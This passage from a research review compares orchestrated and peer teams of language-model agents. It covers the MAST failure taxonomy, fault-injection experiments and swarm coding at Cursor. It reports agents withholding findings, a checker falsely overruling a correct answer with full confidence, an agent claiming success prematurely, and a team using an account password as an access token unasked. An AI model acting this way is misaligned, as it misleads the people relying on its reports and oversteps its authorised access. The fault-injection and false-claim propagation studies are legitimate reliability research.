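|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The formula predicted that the hybrid would do best with all three models, and it was wrong each time. The hybrids scored 39% to 44%, not the predicted 56%. The peers' small advantage on web browsing also disappeared, with the orchestrator's team averaging 46.7% across the three models and the peers 46.0%. Both designs beat the single agent with every model, a better result for teams than the earlier ones on this benchmark.

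Two simpler guides do little better. One is that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many tools, because coordination uses up effort that the tools require. The coefficient behind this claim shrank from −0.330 in the first version to −0.096, and the results on individual tasks do not closely match the claim. Teams did about as well as a single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and much worse on PlanCraft, which has four.

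The other guide is a complexity score from 0 to 1. Teams supposedly help on tasks that score below 0.40 and do harm on tasks that score above it. Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so the score barely separates the two and puts both on the harmful side. It is also partly circular, because one of its inputs is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

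The remaining question is whether agents can do the parts of the task separately, which a developer would ask anyway. This explains the results for finance and crafting, but developers have to judge it themselves. Software repair, for example, can look separable until two repairs affect the same file.

### Matching the links to the task

Kim and colleagues' peers could all talk to one another, but larger groups need not be so densely linked. Orogat and colleagues compared different patterns of links among 4 to 100 agents while keeping the model and the instructions the same. Agents could message only their direct neighbours. The researchers used AgentsNet, a benchmark of coordination puzzles, including these four:

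- In colouring, each agent must choose a different colour from its neighbours.
- In matching, agents must form pairs with neighbours who also choose them.
- In vertex cover, the group must select as few agents as possible so that every link has a selected agent at one end.
- In consensus, all the agents must settle on the same value.

The table shows the results for 100 agents. A small-world network has mostly local links and a few shortcuts, a scale-free network has a few agents with very many links, and a Delaunay network links only nearby points.

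| Pattern of links | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 98% | 68% | 81% | Failed |
| Scale-free | 97% | 68% | 85% | Failed |
| Delaunay | 81% | 0% | 80% | Failed |
| Hierarchy | 98% | 66% | 72% | Failed |
| All linked to all | not tested | 24% (50 agents) | not tested | Succeeded |

Sparse links were enough for colouring, where an agent needs to know only what its neighbours have chosen. For matching, linking every agent to every other did worse than a hierarchy, scoring 24% with 50 agents compared with 80%. But only the fully linked group reached consensus consistently. The company report described earlier contains both kinds of problem. An agent can extract company B's revenue without hearing from the others, but all the agents have to agree on a reporting period.

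The fully linked group also used the fewest tokens on the consensus task, despite having the most links. It finished in three rounds with 2.6 million. The scale-free network failed after 11 rounds and 5.7 million tokens, and the small-world network failed after 15 rounds and 10.7 million.

Orogat and colleagues conclude that topology governs coordination and that more interaction cannot make up for the wrong topology. Their set-up suggests a less strict reading. They allowed 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links a message must cross between the two most distant agents. The small-world network got 15 rounds, so D was 7. If each agent had adopted and passed on the value chosen by the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of, all the agents would have agreed after seven rounds. The sparse networks could carry the necessary information, but the agents did not organize themselves to use it.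 Better models or an explicit rule might succeed where these agents failed. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

They also tested fixed roles by having GPT-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five data sets. Calling the agent a data scientist, a researcher or an engineer made almost no difference. On a set of Yelp reviews, the programs scored about 42 out of 100 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, with or without a job title. Expert instructions raised the score to 96 without a title and to 100 with one. This fits the earlier doubt about whether ChatDev gained from its roles or only from the instructions in them.

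## Why agent teams fail: what the failure taxonomies found

To learn what agents did wrong, and not just how often their team failed, researchers read execution records, which log every message and action in a run. In the best-known study of this kind, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures they found into a taxonomy called MAST. The open-source systems they examined failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, though the tasks differed from system to system.

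### How the researchers built MAST

Six experts began with 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without a list of categories. The experts noted what they saw, compared each note with earlier ones, grouped similar notes and stopped when new records added nothing. The analysis took each expert more than 20 hours.

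Three experts then tested whether they could apply the categories consistently. In each of three rounds they separately labelled five records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree 80% of the time by chance and actually agree 97.6% of the time, κ = 0.176 / 0.20 = 0.88. The experts' average κ in the final rounds was also 0.88. This is high, but it is based on very few records, and the experts had just spent hours settling their differences. On records from two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy, κ was 0.79.

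OpenAI's o1 model did the rest of the labelling. It received each record with the definitions and some labelled examples. In a test, it agreed with 94% of the experts' decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked was wrong. The final dataset has 1,642 records from seven systems, so the shares below are based mostly on o1's judgments.

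Another model may label the same records differently. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 851 of these records using the MAST instructions. Its labels scored 0.363 out of 1 against the original ones on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the 14 types of failure and counts rare types as much as common ones. Since o1 had produced most of the original labels, the low score shows that the two models' labels differ, but not which are right.

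### What went wrong most often

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. "System design" covers failures that Cemri and colleagues trace to the instructions, roles or workflow. "Misalignment" covers breakdowns between agents during the work, and "checking" covers poor verification and stopping too early. The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all the failures found, and one run can have several failures.

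| Failure mode | Group | Share | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | Design | 15.7% | Yes |
| Acting against its own reasoning | Misalignment | 13.2% | Yes |
| Not recognizing when to stop | Design | 12.4% | Yes |
| Disobeying the task specification | Design | 11.8% | Yes |
| Incorrect checking | Checking | 9.1% | Yes |
| No or incomplete checking | Checking | 8.2% | Yes |
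| Drifting off the task | Misalignment | 7.4% | Yes |
| Not asking for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | Yes, from the user |
| Stopping too early | Checking | 6.2% | Yes |
| Losing conversation history | Design | 2.8% | Yes |
| Restarting the conversation | Misalignment | 2.2% | Yes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Misalignment | 1.9% | No |
| Disobeying its role | Design | 1.5% | If it has one |
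| Withholding information | Misalignment | 0.85% | No |

HyperAgent, in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor, repeated steps when it had to fix a fault in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The planner wrote out its opening analysis twice, word for word, and the navigator did the same with its search plan. The team never reproduced the fault, and the planner finally decided to wait for the user.

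In a run of AG2, a framework for building agent teams, one agent correctly explained that a problem about ribbons and gift bows lacked the information needed to solve it. The other agent kept sending the same message telling it to continue, and neither recognized that the work was over.

A user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle that would choose a random word each day and not use a fixed word bank. ChatDev did not follow this specification and produced a program that used a fixed list.

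The second most common failure mode, a mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2% of failures), is hard to distinguish from "withholding information" (0.85%). Cemri and colleagues applied the first label to a run in which HyperAgent's navigator worked out the cause of a fault in pylint, a program that checks code, and proposed a repair, but sent the planner only the location of the code and an excerpt. They applied the second label to another run in which the navigator also failed to pass on a possible repair. Because the two incidents are nearly the same, the low figure for withholding may understate how often useful findings get lost between agents.

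Checking can fail even when the checker has seen the right answer. In one problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five, so 49 hours of work remain. One agent answered 14 and then reviewed another agent's correct solution. It confirmed that 84 − 35 = 49 but still said the other agent had made a calculation error, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, and kept its answer of 14. In other runs, no agent checked the work properly. One AG2 team read "20 fish" as $20 worth of fish, and ChatDev produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, but no agent tested it against the rules of chess.

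Agents also drift off task. An AG2 team that was asked how much a man had spent at a market correctly found $4,500, but then calculated how much he had left and answered $5,500. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, a music agent asked its supervisor for an access token. The supervisor looked among the account passwords, and the team used a password as the token without asking what was needed.

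### How many of these failures need a team?

Only two of the failure modes require a second agent by definition, and together they make up 2.75% of the failures. Adding role violations and failures to ask for clarification raises the figure to about 11%. Single agents fail in similar ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of 120 single-agent runs that found agents repeating actions in loops, reasoning incoherently and ignoring feedback from tools.

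The 2.75% is a lower bound on coordination failures, because a team can also cause a failure that a single agent could have had. For example, the ribbon conversation would have ended sooner without a second agent demanding more. But Cemri and colleagues did not run single agents on the same tasks, so their data cannot show whether teams repeat steps or skip checks more often than single agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves out single-agent failures. For teams under one owner, it includes two kinds of failure: miscoordination, such as a misread message or a bad handoff, and the spread of errors, data or malicious instructions from agent to agent.

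### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on each of two systems. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. For the first repair, they rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. For the second, they changed the system's structure so that work could go back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or the rounds reached a set maximum.

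The AG2 team originally had a student agent and an assistant that could run code. The first fix was a clearer prompt with a section on verification. The second replaced the student and assistant with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
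|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Better instructions | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New structure | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, comes from a set of 32 programs. ChatDev completed 8 of them at first, 11 with better instructions and 13 with the new structure. A difference of five programs could easily be luck. The new structure allowed more rounds of revision, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

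The AG2 results are firmer because they come from 200 mathematics exercises, with the test repeated six times. The improved prompt did at least as well as the new structure with both models, and with GPT-4 the three-agent team did not improve significantly on the original. Unlike the old prompt, the improved one included instructions for what to answer when a problem lacks necessary data. The agents in the ribbon conversation lacked this instruction, which a single agent could follow as well as a team.

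### Is the organization or the model at fault?

Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come more from how a team is organized than from the limits of its agents, and they conjecture that better models alone will not be enough. They compare agent teams to human organizations, where capable people can still fail together if the structure is bad. Their best evidence is a comparison of MetaGPT and ChatDev, both running GPT-4o on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

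But their own data also show a large effect of the model. They ran both systems with two open models, 100 times for each combination, and published how often each mode occurred. Adding up these counts gives the average number of failure modes per run:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Replacing Qwen with CodeLlama multiplies failures by 2.7 in both systems, while replacing MetaGPT with ChatDev multiplies them by only 1.4. CodeLlama is a much weaker model, so two similar models would give a smaller ratio, but the claim that organization matters more than the model does not hold here. The names of the failure categories can mislead readers about the model's effect. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the system's design was the same.

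It is also unclear whether many of these failures affect a run's success. ChatDev repeated steps in 20% of its successful runs and 20% of its failed ones, while MetaGPT disobeyed the specification in 33% of its successful runs and only 17% of its failed ones. Cemri and colleagues consider some failures, such as not recognizing when to stop, especially harmful because they appeared only in failed runs. However, the percentages suggest about 30 runs per system, which would mean that each system failed to recognize when to stop in only about two runs.

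The repairs support the narrower conclusion that developers can get better results from the same model by giving it clearer instructions and better checks. It is less certain whether they also need to reorganize the agent team.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

A taxonomy describes what kind of failure occurred. To repair a system, a developer also has to know which agent made the mistake and when. The standard test of methods for identifying these automatically is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed team runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains that an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts.

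One example shows why it is difficult to find the step that caused a failure. A team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. Its program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and that answer went into the final report. Several messages contain the mistake, but only one agent introduced it. BLADE therefore examines handoffs to determine whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. On 1,228 failed runs, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model judging the whole record at once.

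The first methods tested on Who&When identified the step that caused the failure in 25.5% of runs in one half of the dataset and 8.8% in the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two agents. The first turns the record of a run into a map of which agents used which others' work. The second starts near the visible failure and moves back along the map, blaming an earlier step only if the original record supports it. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from this method with the percentage from reading the record alone.

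| Method | Automatically assembled teams: agent | step | Magentic-One: agent | step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reads the record | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the map | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Failures are harder to trace in the runs from Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, than in those from the automatically assembled teams. This is some evidence against the argument that a lead agent makes responsibility easy to trace, although the two sets of runs differ in other ways too. The layout of the record also affects accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 21% to 48%, without adding any information.

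*ASCon* (2026) instead trains a specialized model, and reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 63.9% in identifying the step. These results are from its main test, which is separate from Who&When. A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying successful runs partway and then inserting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because existing methods already find nearly all the errors in them, so teams are harder to debug, whether or not they make more errors.

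Naagarajan and Streif doubt that all of this accuracy reflects an understanding of the failure. In the data they built from a customer-service benchmark, always blaming the last step was right most of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent stopped before finishing, and by convention the label for an omission goes near the end. They could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those this rule did little better than chance. Several published methods clearly outperform such rules on other data, but many failures may have no single decisive mistake.

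### Do orchestrators and peers fail differently?

MAST cannot be used to answer this question, because none of the seven systems it covers is a group of equals working without a lead or a fixed workflow. It also has no specific failure mode for an agent that abandons a correct answer under peer pressure, which Wynn and colleagues observed in debates. The closest category, ignoring another agent's input, is the opposite problem.

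Liu and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They sorted 851 MAST records by topology and found that the types of failure differed far more than chance would explain. Information got lost in chains of agents, while teams with a central agent had more trouble checking their work. But each topology was represented by only one system: ChatDev for chains, Magentic-One for centralized teams, and MetaGPT for teams with a shared message pool. Magentic-One also answered general questions, while the other two wrote programs, so the tasks or the software could explain the difference. None of the 851 records came from a peer system. The researchers added peer runs from other collections, but these included many deliberately inserted faults, which partly determine which failures appear.

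Other studies cover only one of the two architectures. In *TraceElephant*, a benchmark introduced by *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18 to 29% of failures, and agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other concrete work were responsible for about half. A team usually has one orchestrator and several workers, so these shares do not mean that an orchestrator is more reliable than a worker. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a taxonomy of multi-round discussions between peers. It is based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so the same patterns may be common in successful ones.

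*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting failures that seem more specific to each design. Agents that criticized one another suppressed a correct minority view. A pipeline gave a confident probability because its later stages never checked the evidence from earlier ones. A group seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of its estimates, a failure that did not fit any one MAST mode well. These are single cases, but they suggest which failures to look for when comparing designs.

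The evidence on newer models is also incomplete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating steps was still the most common failure with all three, though GPT-OSS-120B had 86 instances and Gemini had 36. Incorrect checking was much more strongly associated with failure than in the 2025 data. With Gemini, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves a wrong result has checked it incorrectly.

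*MAESTRO* (2026) likewise found that each model had its own pattern of failures, and that models acting as judges disagreed about the causes even when judging the same answers. A change in the shares since 2025 could therefore come from the agents, their tasks or the model that assigns the labels. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the original systems on the original tasks with newer models, and have the same annotator label the old and new records.

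## How errors spread and whether a lead agent stops them

Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a checker reviews every step and catches half the errors in time for the agent to fix them, the error rate per step falls to 2.5% and the success rate rises to about 78% (0.975¹⁰). But the checks add at least ten turns, which makes the run at least twice as long.

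A single check at the end takes fewer turns. If it catches half of the failed runs, the agent repeats 20% of all runs and succeeds on 60% of those, which raises the overall success rate to 72%. This adds an average of about three turns per run, one for the check and two for the repeats. However, a final check comes too late if an early mistake has already led the agent to delete a file or email a customer.

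Both calculations assume that the checker never rejects correct work and is equally likely to catch any error. The calculations apply to a single agent as much as to a team. A team has more handoffs, where errors can enter but can also be caught, and supporters of a lead agent expect it to catch them.

### What the 17.2 figure counts

In the most quoted evidence on how errors spread, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent. The factor is 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. They attribute the last figure to the orchestrator checking the workers' output before combining it.

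The amplification figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, although the first version of the study defined amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534 = 1.87.

The enlarged version calls the figures trace-level amplification because they come from analyzing the text in execution records. Task-level amplification is based on a comparison of final results. An error in a worker's notes can count at the trace level even if it never affects the answer.

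The published success rates are enough to calculate task-level failure ratios. On the original four benchmarks, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and the single agent on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18. The table also gives the ratios for the two benchmarks where teams did best and worst.

| Architecture | Trace level | Task level, four benchmarks | Finance Agent | PlanCraft |
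|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.66 |

At the task level, the orchestrator's advantage over peers disappears.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents in a team that had a second route for the same information. The team completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence along the way. The team would therefore score very poorly on a trace-level measure of reliability, despite a perfect task-level score.

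Kim and colleagues' other measurements are also much less dramatic than 17.2. By their count of factual errors, independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent, while the three designs with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. They also sorted the errors by kind, with these rates in percent:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
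| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 9.1 | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.3 | – |
| Coordination failure | – | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.4 |

These figures modestly support using a lead agent. The orchestrator's team had contradiction and omission rates two to three percentage points lower than the peers, and the same rate of numerical error. Peers who read one another's work got most of the benefit without a lead. The independent agents did badly partly because their final step only joined the outputs, so any agent's mistake entered the result uncorrected.

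Amplification was also not a significant predictor of success by itself in the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results. The first version of their paper reported that errors spread more in tasks with many tools, with a coefficient of −0.097, but in the enlarged version the coefficient is 0.022 and not significant. The regression could hardly have isolated the effect, because it gives each architecture the same amplification figure on every benchmark. The variable therefore takes only five values and works much like a label for the architecture.

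### Teams with one faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how errors spread more directly in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each team unreliable without telling the others, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering about a fifth of the lines in its messages. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts is better.

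| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The programmer | A tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | An assistant or programmer | An agent it talks with | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | One debater or solver | A judge or critic | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both methods of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which always sees several versions of an answer from agents working on the same subtask. That explanation supports redundancy more than a lead. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only programmer, so the tester had no other version to compare. An orchestrator that assigns companies A, B and C to three different workers has the same problem, since it receives only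 one account of each company.

The measured gap between the structures may also be larger than the real one. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the programming tasks, while both hierarchical systems ran all four kinds of task. Faulty agents did the most damage in programming, with an average drop of 22.6% compared with 4.7% in translation. The judge was also never the faulty agent in this comparison.

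Huang and colleagues also found that a team can limit the spread of errors without a hierarchy. They added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages, and told the other agents to challenge what they received. In the two most vulnerable systems, a chain and a flat one, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Errors introduced into messages sometimes helped, raising the debate system's score for judging texts by up to 12.1%, perhaps because an obvious mistake gave the other debater something to argue against.

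*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems running GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 by fault injection, a method from reliability engineering in which testers deliberately cause faults. The 15 kinds of fault included missing facts, badly formatted commands and duplicate messages. The robustness score is the share of previously solved tasks that a system still solves after the fault. The table compares MetaGPT, a pipeline, with Table-Critic, in which a judge can send an answer back for correction. Each range covers the two models' scores.

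| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | above 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent told to trust another's work | 0% | 6–71% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that loops contain errors better than pipelines. The gap is large, but MetaGPT wrote short programs, which fail if one line is wrong, while Table-Critic answered questions about tables. This difference in tasks affects the third row less. When the user's request was contradictory or vague, the judge saved relatively few tasks from failure, because it was checking the answer against the same bad request.

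When a fault removed an important fact, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes, while the third system, Camel, kept about 67%. MetaGPT did better because its agents could recover the missing fact from their shared pool of messages. MetaGPT also used ordinary code to filter out duplicate and circular messages before any agent had to interpret them, and robustness stayed above 93%.

A stronger model helped when it could compare a claim with its source. After Jia and colleagues inserted false facts into MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes while DeepSeek-V3 kept only 23%, because GPT-5 checked what it received against the original task.

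The order reversed when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the agent it was checking, and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 kept 71% of its successes and GPT-5 only 6%. GPT-5 obeyed and approved the wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction. A developer cannot rely on a model to disobey only the bad instructions, so this does not make DeepSeek-V3 the better checker. The result is still a problem for orchestrators, because they need workers that follow instructions closely, and such workers will also follow mistaken instructions.

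### When the lead is wrong

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report, explains that if an orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialists, the mistake affects every worker after it, and the workers generally cannot see enough of the task to notice.

Whether a lead agent helps depends on how many errors it catches and how often it gives wrong instructions. Suppose a report needs three correct parts and each worker gets its part right 95% of the time. If the task has already been divided correctly and nobody checks the parts, the report is right 86% of the time. A lead that catches half of the workers' errors raises this to 93%. But if the lead gives wrong instructions more than 7.5% of the time, the team does worse than it would without a lead. With ten workers, the limit rises to 23% because there are more errors for the lead to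 catch. A large team can therefore benefit from a lead even though the lead is a single point of failure, as long as it catches half the errors.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a false claim spreads once one agent has accepted it. They planted a claim, followed it from message to message, and counted an agent as affected if its output repeated the claim or relied on it. They model the spread much as an epidemiologist would model an infection. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, then

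sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an affected agent passes the claim on to a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. The claim spreads at first if βρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how closely the agents are connected. ρ is 2 for a lead that exchanges messages with four workers and 4 for five peers who all talk to one another.

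| Topology | β | δ | Share of agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub in the centre | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Peers | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The claim reached every agent in the team with a hub and, more slowly, nearly every agent in the peer team. With five agents, βρ would be about 1.3 for the hub and 1.5 for the peers, both far above δ. The low δ values matter more than the difference in topology, because they mean agents almost never dropped the claim once they accepted it. Slower spread would help only if something corrected the claim in the meantime. Xie and colleagues added software that traces claims through the messages and intervenes when necessary, without changing who talks to whom. It kept the error from taking hold in the final round in at least 89% of runs.

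Peers can also make a mistake harder to correct by agreeing too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* looked at which errors follow one another in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Discussions of medical questions, which drew more on evidence, recovered better than discussions of ethics. A language model asked to predict premature agreement one round ahead did little better than chance, so a lead agent watching the discussion might not know when to step in.

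Studies agree less on how often lead agents cause failures in practice. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined systems for research, programming, web browsing and document search, and describes an "Orchestrator Bottleneck". Failures typically came from losing track of the overall logic of a long task rather than from a lack of suitable tools. Two earlier results suggest otherwise. Orchestrators and planners caused less than a third of the failures in the TraceElephant benchmark, and Kim and colleagues' mixed teams did slightly worse with weak workers than with a weak orchestrator.

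Some of a lead's mistakes are hard to count because the result looks normal. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gives the example of a lead sending a request to the wrong specialist, and the specialist still returning a plausible answer. A lead can also receive all the information it needs and fail to combine it correctly. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes 1,620 experiments with the Silo-Bench benchmark, in which agents exchanged the right information but often could not combine it into a correct answer.

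### What a checker needs to see

The largest fault-injection study seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' result for hierarchies. Zhou and colleagues applied 15,882 faults to messages in three designs, using 100 tasks and three models. In the sequential design, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which reported to an agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor assigned the task to a worker, then checked the evidence itself. The third design, which they call flat, was the sequential one, except that the worker's evidence also went directly to the final agent. The flat design succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, the sequential design in 3.3% and the hierarchical design in 3.2%.

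The two studies use "hierarchical" differently. Huang and colleagues' judge saw several answers to the same question, while the supervisor in the other study received one message from one worker. In both studies, the systems that coped best were those whose final agent had another source to fall back on, regardless of which agents reported to which.

The 50-point gap is specific to the faults that Zhou and colleagues chose. Five of their six fault types affected the last handoff of evidence, and the second route carried a copy made before the fault. When they instead blocked the original instruction to the worker, the three designs performed within half a percentage point of each other. A worker that never gets the right instruction produces no correct evidence for a second route to deliver. For the same reason, a second route offers little protection against a lead that gives bad instructions.

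A correctly placed verifier still missed errors. In one run, it accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence because the message was otherwise in order. Among failures caused by such incomplete messages, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of a problem. When the final handoff never arrived, every failure gave an immediate sign. An orchestrator that reads summaries is exposed to incomplete messages, since a summary that omits company B's June year-end still looks complete.

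The researchers then had the software check whether the evidence met the task's requirements and, if it did not, fetch it again from the source. On one set of tasks, this raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. They also varied how many messages the fault could reach. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded.

| Messages affected | One route | One route, with protection | Two routes | Two routes, with protection |
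|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff of evidence | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| That handoff and any replacement | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protection worked only while some correct evidence could still get through. Sending another copy of corrupted evidence did not help, but a fresh observation did. On a common set of faults, using a different model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route for evidence rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

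The faults in that comparison were in the messages, not in the agents' reasoning, so it does not show how independent a checker's judgment needs to be. If the worker and the checker misread a filing in the same way, fetching it again will not help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such correlated errors weaken both redundancy and any checker that runs on the same model as the workers. A contradictory request from the user creates a similar problem even when the worker and the checker run on different models.

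These experiments suggest that a checker's access to evidence matters most. Its position determines whether it can act before other agents build on a mistake, and its independence is most important when the evidence is available but easy to misread. A lead agent is well positioned but often lacks the evidence. In the company report, it could ask each worker for the filing page that states the reporting period and compare the dates itself.

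Checking for errors need not mean rereading all the evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared a system that always fetched the evidence again with one that did so only when a check failed. In runs without faults, the second system made 13 to 15% fewer web requests and succeeded just as often.

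## What happens with tens to thousands of agents on one project

Most controlled studies use teams of fewer than ten agents. Evidence about larger groups comes mainly from companies that had a swarm write one large program and then described the result. These case studies usually lack a comparison with a single agent on the same budget, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong in a swarm than of whether it was worth its cost.

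Swarms mostly write software, partly because programmers already have tools for working in large groups. The project's files are in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Each agent edits its own copy, saves its changes as a commit and merges the commit into the shared version. If two agents have changed the same lines, the version control software, usually Git, reports a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what the lines should be.

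### Cursor's equal agents

Late in 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, asked a single agent to build a web browser. It lost track of its work, got stuck on details and claimed success much too early. Lin describes the teams of agents that followed in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and, at greater length, in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

The first team's agents had equal standing and shared a file showing what each was doing. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file to keep others from changing it, enter its claim and release the lock. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

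Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, and a write failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took on a hard problem from beginning to end.

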